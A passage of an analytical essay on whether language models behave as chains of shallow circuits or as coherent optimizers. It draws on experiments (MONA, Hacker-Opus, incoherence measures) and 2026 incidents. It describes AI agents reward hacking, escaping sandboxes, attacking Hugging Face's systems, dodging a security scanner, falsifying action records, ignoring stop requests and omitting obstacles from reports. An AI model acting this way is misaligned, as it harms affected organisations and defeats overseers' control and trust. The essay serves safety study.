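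Both replies depend on something that judges whole plans. An AI with this safeguard would resemble a single optimizer with honesty among its aims more than a collection of individually aligned circuits. If the replies are right, a chain may need such a judge to stay safe, even though the judge is dangerous when it ranks plans by a bad proxy.

### Counting the combinations

Developers could not check every possible chain in advance. Suppose a model has 10¹⁵ circuits, the upper end of the post author's guess. Even if developers could check each one, the circuits would form

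10¹⁵ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁰

ordered pairs. More generally, N circuits can form Nᴸ chains of length L, so every additional link multiplies the number by N. The table shows how long the checking would take at a million checks per second, both for 10¹⁵ circuits and for the 100 million that the capacity estimate allowed.

| Chain length | 100 million circuits | 10¹⁵ circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 32 years |
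| 2 | about 320 years | about 3 × 10¹⁶ years |
| 3 | about 32 billion years | about 3 × 10³¹ years |

Checking all the pairs among 10¹⁵ circuits would take about two million times the age of the universe. This calculation also assumes that there is a definite list of circuits, which the GPT-2 experiments by Chen and colleagues give reason to doubt.

The checking proposal would be more practical if models used very few of the possible chains. If each of 100 million circuits passed its results to only ten others, developers could check all billion connected pairs in about 17 minutes. But checking all 10¹⁷ possible chains of ten circuits would still take about 3,000 years.

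Developers could also check a random sample of the chains that a model actually produces. If none of three million sampled chains is harmful, they can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about one in a million, however many chains are possible. But if the harmful chains have the highest proxy scores, someone who runs 1,024 chains and keeps the highest-scoring one could raise a rate of one in a million to about one in a thousand. New kinds of tasks or further training could also change the rate.

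The best way to rescue the proposal would be to find a property that every circuit preserves. Developers would have to define a set of "acceptable" states of the work, none of them harmful. If the work starts in an acceptable state, and every circuit turns acceptable states into acceptable states, then a chain of any length is safe. Developers would need to check each circuit only once, though the check would have to cover every acceptable state the circuit might receive. Programmers use this reasoning to prove that a loop works correctly however many times it runs, and it's one way engineers can build large systems that keep the properties of their parts.

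"Acceptable" is difficult to define. For a coding model, developers could require that the test files stay unchanged, and the surrounding software could block changes to them. The model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Requiring honest work would forbid this, but honesty is much harder to check. In Soares's story, every state passes the detector, but some are deceptive.

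Small gaps in checking add up over a long chain, as rare extreme errors do. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful error, about 63% of chains with 10,000 steps will contain at least one. Correlated errors would be concentrated in fewer chains, and correcting mistakes along the way would reduce the harm. But training that aligns almost all circuits could still leave many long chains with a harmful step.

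### Removing the reward for setting up later steps

Developers can also try to stop training from searching for harmful combinations. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), at Google DeepMind. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs a combination of at least two steps to get the high reward. A step, such as one turn of a conversation, is everything the agent does before it receives a reward or a response from its environment.

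Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

so an early action can earn credit for making later rewards easier to get. MONA instead uses

reward now + the overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer has to judge the step without seeing what it led to. An agent can therefore learn a long plan, but training encourages only steps whose value the overseer can see in advance.

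In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was exploiting this strongly. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list was already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every test. Later in training, the agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better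 programs.

This experiment tests fairly directly whether a chain of acceptable steps is itself acceptable. The repeated test was valid and correct, and the program passed it, so each step satisfied its own check. The harm came from the combination, which ordinary training reinforced by rewarding the test-writing step for the program's later success. The MONA agent received the same scores for each step, but its training did not reward the earlier step for later success, so it did not learn the hack.

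The result doesn't show that the ordinary agent contained a planner. Training might have strengthened two stored habits together: writing trivial tests and writing programs that pass them. So a multi-step hack can come from optimization that took place during training. The lookup-table post raises the same suspicion about optimization in general.

Another experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarized an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, whereas the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

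0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinarily trained agent exceeded this score without alerting the monitor. It wrote more negative summaries for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, its performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality influenced its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change did not affect it.

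The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later found a better one that relied on coordination.

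Longer sequences appeared in a small grid world, where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole and a camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to consider rewards far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, collecting the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, agents needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but they still performed well without the hack when they looked ahead by some intermediate range.

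MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the summary's tone, and the hack returned.

MONA also does not solve the problem of combination within a step. In the programming task, a step could be up to 4,096 tokens long, which allows thousands of forward passes and a good deal of searching. The agent could hack in a single step by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use steps no larger than they can evaluate accurately. They also warn that MONA only removes training's incentive for multi-step hacks. An agent might still stumble on one, or pursue one because of a character it acquired in other training.

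A commenter on a list of proposed safety properties grouped myopia with narrow tools and readable intermediate steps, because all three rely on breaking a system into safe parts. The commenter expected that studying how the parts combine would add more than further proposals of this kind. This criticism applies only partly to MONA, because MONA changes how training links one step to the next. Most of the harmful combinations are still possible, but training no longer searches for them by rewarding early steps for later success.

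The drawback of MONA is that agents also miss good strategies that nobody understands in advance. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues proved that MONA would find the best possible strategy if the approval perfectly predicted future reward under ideal play, so the size of the drawback depends on the overseer's foresight. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm.

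## What AI agents do under pressure to score well

In March 2026, *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* could still describe language models' misbehaviour as opportunistic. The post also gave a timeframe for the "Just you wait" reply. If models were only then becoming full agents, the problems of strong optimization should appear by the end of 2026 or in the five years after.

The two accounts predict different kinds of cheating. If a model picks stored circuits by surface features, it should try short, familiar tricks one after another and stop when they run out. If its chain of thought works as a single optimizer, its cheating should adapt to circumstances, continue past obstacles and include steps that only help much later.

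Evidence that a model knows it is cheating is less useful for deciding between the two explanations. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report from an organization that tests AI models, describes systems that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. When asked, the same systems showed they knew users didn't want this and disavowed such strategies. A single optimizer aimed at the score would behave this way, but so would a collection of circuits in which one answers questions about honesty and another writes the code.

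The number of steps in a hack is more informative. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (September 2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI risk, notes that several sources had seen exploits become longer and more complex. The clearest case was in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests of several models' hacking ability. During the tests, the models escaped their isolated computers, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this. In each task, it had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks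 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI intended these agents to work separately, but they found an unapproved way to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours, the agents had a general way to produce the hidden text without solving the task. But they had read the published description of the test and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. Most of their later work was aimed at fooling that check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

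The check didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. Some agents kept attacking for days after they had found the correct text, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

This behavior was no longer opportunistic in the post's sense. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments sent during its active periods. Some agents recruited others with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the group information about the scorer. An agent that always took the best immediate score would never agree to this. This sacrifice resembles the poor opening in the twenty-step example, except that the later reward goes to other agents. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contained small tests of this. Where the agents stated a motive in their reasoning,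 it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

The group was still far from a single mind that ranks every plan by one objective. Agents disrupted each other's work and ignored requests to stop. One agent paused because it recognized that it should not run unauthorized code on a real company's systems. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents refused to take part. Others stopped their own tasks and collected whatever access might be useful to the group. In those cases, the agents seem to have responded mainly to the latest message at each step, as in a chain with no shared ranking of plans.

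Wijk and colleagues also warn that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

Producing the hidden text without solving the task was ordinary reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face was stranger, because the agents were pursuing a proxy that existed only in their reasoning. The attack didn't raise the real score or improve anything the score was meant to measure, and it left OpenAI and Hugging Face worse off than if nobody had run the test. The agents' errors were also strongly correlated, because about 95% of the agents were copies of one model and they could read the same messages. As a result, a single mistake about the scorer misled hundreds of them.

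OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. But in a test the company built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive that operates everywhere. It is consistent with both a selector that responds to context and an optimizer that takes its goal from its instructions.

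Like OpenAI's models, Claude models have done such things. Anthropic identified four incidents in which they gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. One happened in January 2026, two months before the lookup-table post appeared.

### Models that keep trying

On July 13, the agents in the Hugging Face incident turned back to OpenAI's own networks, and they continued until a security alert exposed them on July 19. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case of such persistence in a different setting, involving an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. When earlier models ran into the limits of their isolated computer, they stopped and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around those limits.

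In one test, the model tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a new way to lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, and this gave a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions and then posted its results there. Other participants picked up the method, and several later records cite it.

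The model made the discovery and broke the restriction because it kept trying. A model that relied on a store of tricks and gave up when none of them fit would have done neither. But the model did not need an unusual objective of its own to break the restriction, because it was following written instructions that conflicted with others. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember made a model stay aligned for longer. A chain of short circuits can therefore go wrong because the model forgets a constraint along the way but still pursues its goal.

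In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and wrote openly that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result, so it paused access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole run. Checking circuits one at a time would miss this kind of failure, which occurred in actual use.

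### Training a model to cheat

Incidents cannot show what caused the behaviour, because so much differs between one model and the next. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale reinforcement learning on 80 production environments (tasks together with their software and graders) that they knew were hackable. They wanted to approximate a real training run in which developers had made little effort to prevent reward hacking. They called the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

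The researchers then put the model in simulations, some based on that summer's incidents. It broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. In one simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack but stopped for ethical reasons, then carried out one itself. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

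Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader, or when the grader would not reward any misbehaviour. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. One of them said that ordinary alignment tests would reveal almost nothing wrong.

Earlier experiments had found much wider effects, known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general. It recommended theft as a way to make money and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a separate Anthropic experiment, all six measures of misalignment began to rise at about the point where a model hacked successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. They didn't rise in a comparison run that penalized hacking.

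Wide spread is a problem for the idea that developers can adjust circuits one at a time, because training on code should then leave opinions about history unchanged. Some shared part of the network must affect both. That part could be an optimizer, but a general disposition to play a villain would have the same effect. In the insecure-code work, the spread could disappear if the user gave an innocent reason for wanting the code, such as a security class. Something similar may have limited the spread in Hacker-Opus, if training taught it to associate cheating only with graded tasks.

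A simple internal signal might make that distinction. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* compares the activations of the language model Qwen3.6-27B when it is told to expect automatic grading and when it is told to expect a human evaluator. Adding the difference back into the model's activations changed its rates of violent actions, falsehoods and reward hacking. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. The signal looks much like the shallow selector in the lookup-table account, but the process it switches on may itself be a search.

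*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, distinguishes two kinds of bad behaviour. The first consists of reflexes that training once rewarded, such as an irritating writing style that continues however often the user objects. In the second, the model pursues reward flexibly and changes its behaviour when a different action would earn more. Nostalgebraist thought most everyday faults of language models were reflexes and the large incidents were the flexible kind.

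This nearly divides the cases between the two accounts, and it suggests an experiment in which researchers change what the model believes the grader wants and see whether its behaviour follows. A critic in the comments, who had worked on such experiments, said that models do adapt this way and that they also regularly hack rewards in everyday coding. Nostalgebraist already accepted the first point, so the two disagreed mostly about how often models adapt this way in ordinary use. Another commenter suggested a spectrum. When a model can guess the exact grader, it may do everything it can to satisfy it, but when the grading is complex and hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

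OpenAI reports that training versions of several leading models reasoned about their graders without special prompting. It also found that this reasoning increased as o3 and later models were trained for capability.

Hacker-Opus is therefore the best behavioural evidence so far for an optimizer split between the weights and a long chain of text and actions. Training put the standard, satisfying the grader, into the weights, and the model used the chain to work out how to meet it. Short circuits could carry out every step, but a set of reflexes explains the long attacks less well, unless the 80 environments had already taught most of the moves. The experiment also supports the suspicion behind MONA that rewarding a model for results can teach it harmful combinations of steps.

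How far cheating spreads also depends on the model. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training GPT-4.1 on tasks where hacking did only minor harm raised its rate of hacking on unseen tasks with more serious harm from 28% to 78%. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which uses about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that a tendency to hack spread readily across problems in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models and much less in Qwen 3. Neither the short-circuit account nor the single-optimizer account predicts that difference, so claims about what language models in general do when trained to cheat need some caution.

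### How often models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably say so.

How often agents exploit shortcuts varies with their training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none of them, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, took 13.9%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that all the leading models tested exploited flaws in their instructions, and that reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate. Byrnes expected such an increase, but it also fits the lookup-table account, in which training stores whatever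 scored well.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published reward-hacking rates for newer models. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked rewards 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

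The low rates support the post's claim that developers can reduce bad behaviour without making models less capable, since Astra is among the strongest models available. They are less reassuring for long runs. If an agent has a hundred independent opportunities to cheat, a rate of 0.8% gives it a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and a rate of 4.1% gives it a 98% chance.

A low rate could also mean that a model recognizes the test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report on the model, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. A model that had lost its bad circuits and a model that pursued the grader's approval would both score well on a test that visibly punishes cheating. Gray Swan's figures can't distinguish the two without a comparison to work in which the model saw no sign of a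 test.

### Consistent errors and random ones

The single-optimizer account expects a misaligned model to fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail this way by running them at least 30 times on most questions and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model whose answers average 11 with a standard deviation of 2 has a mean squared error of 5, with 1 from bias and 4 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.8.

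The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error was random. This might be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. More of the error was still random in the long attempts, although accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

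The researchers also trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They learned the objective sooner than they learned to follow it consistently over many steps.

These results fit a chain of short circuits whose small errors accumulate, and they count against the idea that models become steady optimizers just by getting larger. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They also argue theoretically that, of all systems that change over time, vanishingly few optimize a fixed objective. That argument is weak on its own, because systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training easily produces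 them.

A more serious objection is that the measure cannot detect most Goodharting. In the software tests, the target was to pass the unit tests, so a program that cheated to pass them all would count as having no error. The researchers acknowledge the underlying problem. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what people intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would come to dominate as models improve if the objective is badly specified. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a model that competently pursues a flawed proxy, and they conclude that research on reward hacking matters more.

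Incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 4 to 0.1 and variance from 4 to 0.9, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9 even though total error drops from 8 to 1.

Random errors are harmless only if nobody selects among them, because selection can turn them into a consistent bias. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, which the researchers confirmed with groups of up to 32. Best-of-n sampling instead favours errors that get too high a proxy score. Reinforcement learning can do the same when a model finds a hack by chance and training strengthens it.

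The Hugging Face incident had features of both kinds of failure. It was partly an accident, with agents working against each other for no gain, but they also kept targeting the same scorer for days. Hägele and colleagues note that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. The agents' shared messages could correct some of it, because one agent could continue where another had failed. The experiments by Hägele and colleagues measured older models than those in the incident, each working alone.

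### The forecast of a plateau

*LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* also predicted some further gains in capability from training, followed by a plateau, or else a trade in which models lost abilities that are hard to measure and gained ones that are easy to measure. A related essay, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, models should do badly at rare tasks, such as chess with slightly altered rules.

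AI models have helped settle famous open problems, which is among the rarest of tasks. By May 2026, the long-running model that evaded OpenAI's restrictions had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified the proof the next day. A version of 76,000 lines followed within a week.

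AI progress had not plateaued by December 2026, at least in mathematics. Each small step of the proof may resemble something in the training data, as a defender of the lookup-table picture could argue. But if that resemblance counts as "sufficiently similar", the theory rules out almost nothing. The remaining difficulty was putting the steps together, and the post had expressed doubt that a chain passing on one token at a time could search well enough to do that.

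The shorter proof can be used to estimate roughly how much selection a chain with a checker can build up. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's next line is acceptable half the time. If nothing checked the lines, the chance of getting 76,000 acceptable lines in a row would be 1 in 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰, so success would represent 76,000 bits of optimization. With a checker that rejected each bad line immediately, the model would need only about 152,000 attempts. By comparison, picking the best of 100 million stored circuits provides about 27 bits.

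The illustration leaves out the hardest part, which is judging which valid steps are worth taking. A checker can confirm that a line is valid, but not that it leads towards the theorem. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, until Claude moved well ahead of him near the end, so we can't tell from the proof how much of the strategy came from search by the model, or whether that search used anything beyond short circuits and written notes. But the proof does rule out the view that chains of thought are too narrow a channel for very strong optimization.

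The proxy was almost perfect, so this optimization did not turn into Goodharting. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as stated is true, which leaves practically no error for selection to exploit. The Hugging Face agents were also persistent and inventive, but they were aiming at a score they could get without doing the work. The two results differ more because of the proxy than because of the length of the chain.

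The other half of the post's forecast has held up better. The honesty of a model's account of its own work is much harder to grade than a mathematical proof, which is about the easiest model output to measure. In the safety report that *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews, OpenAI found that its newest models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.
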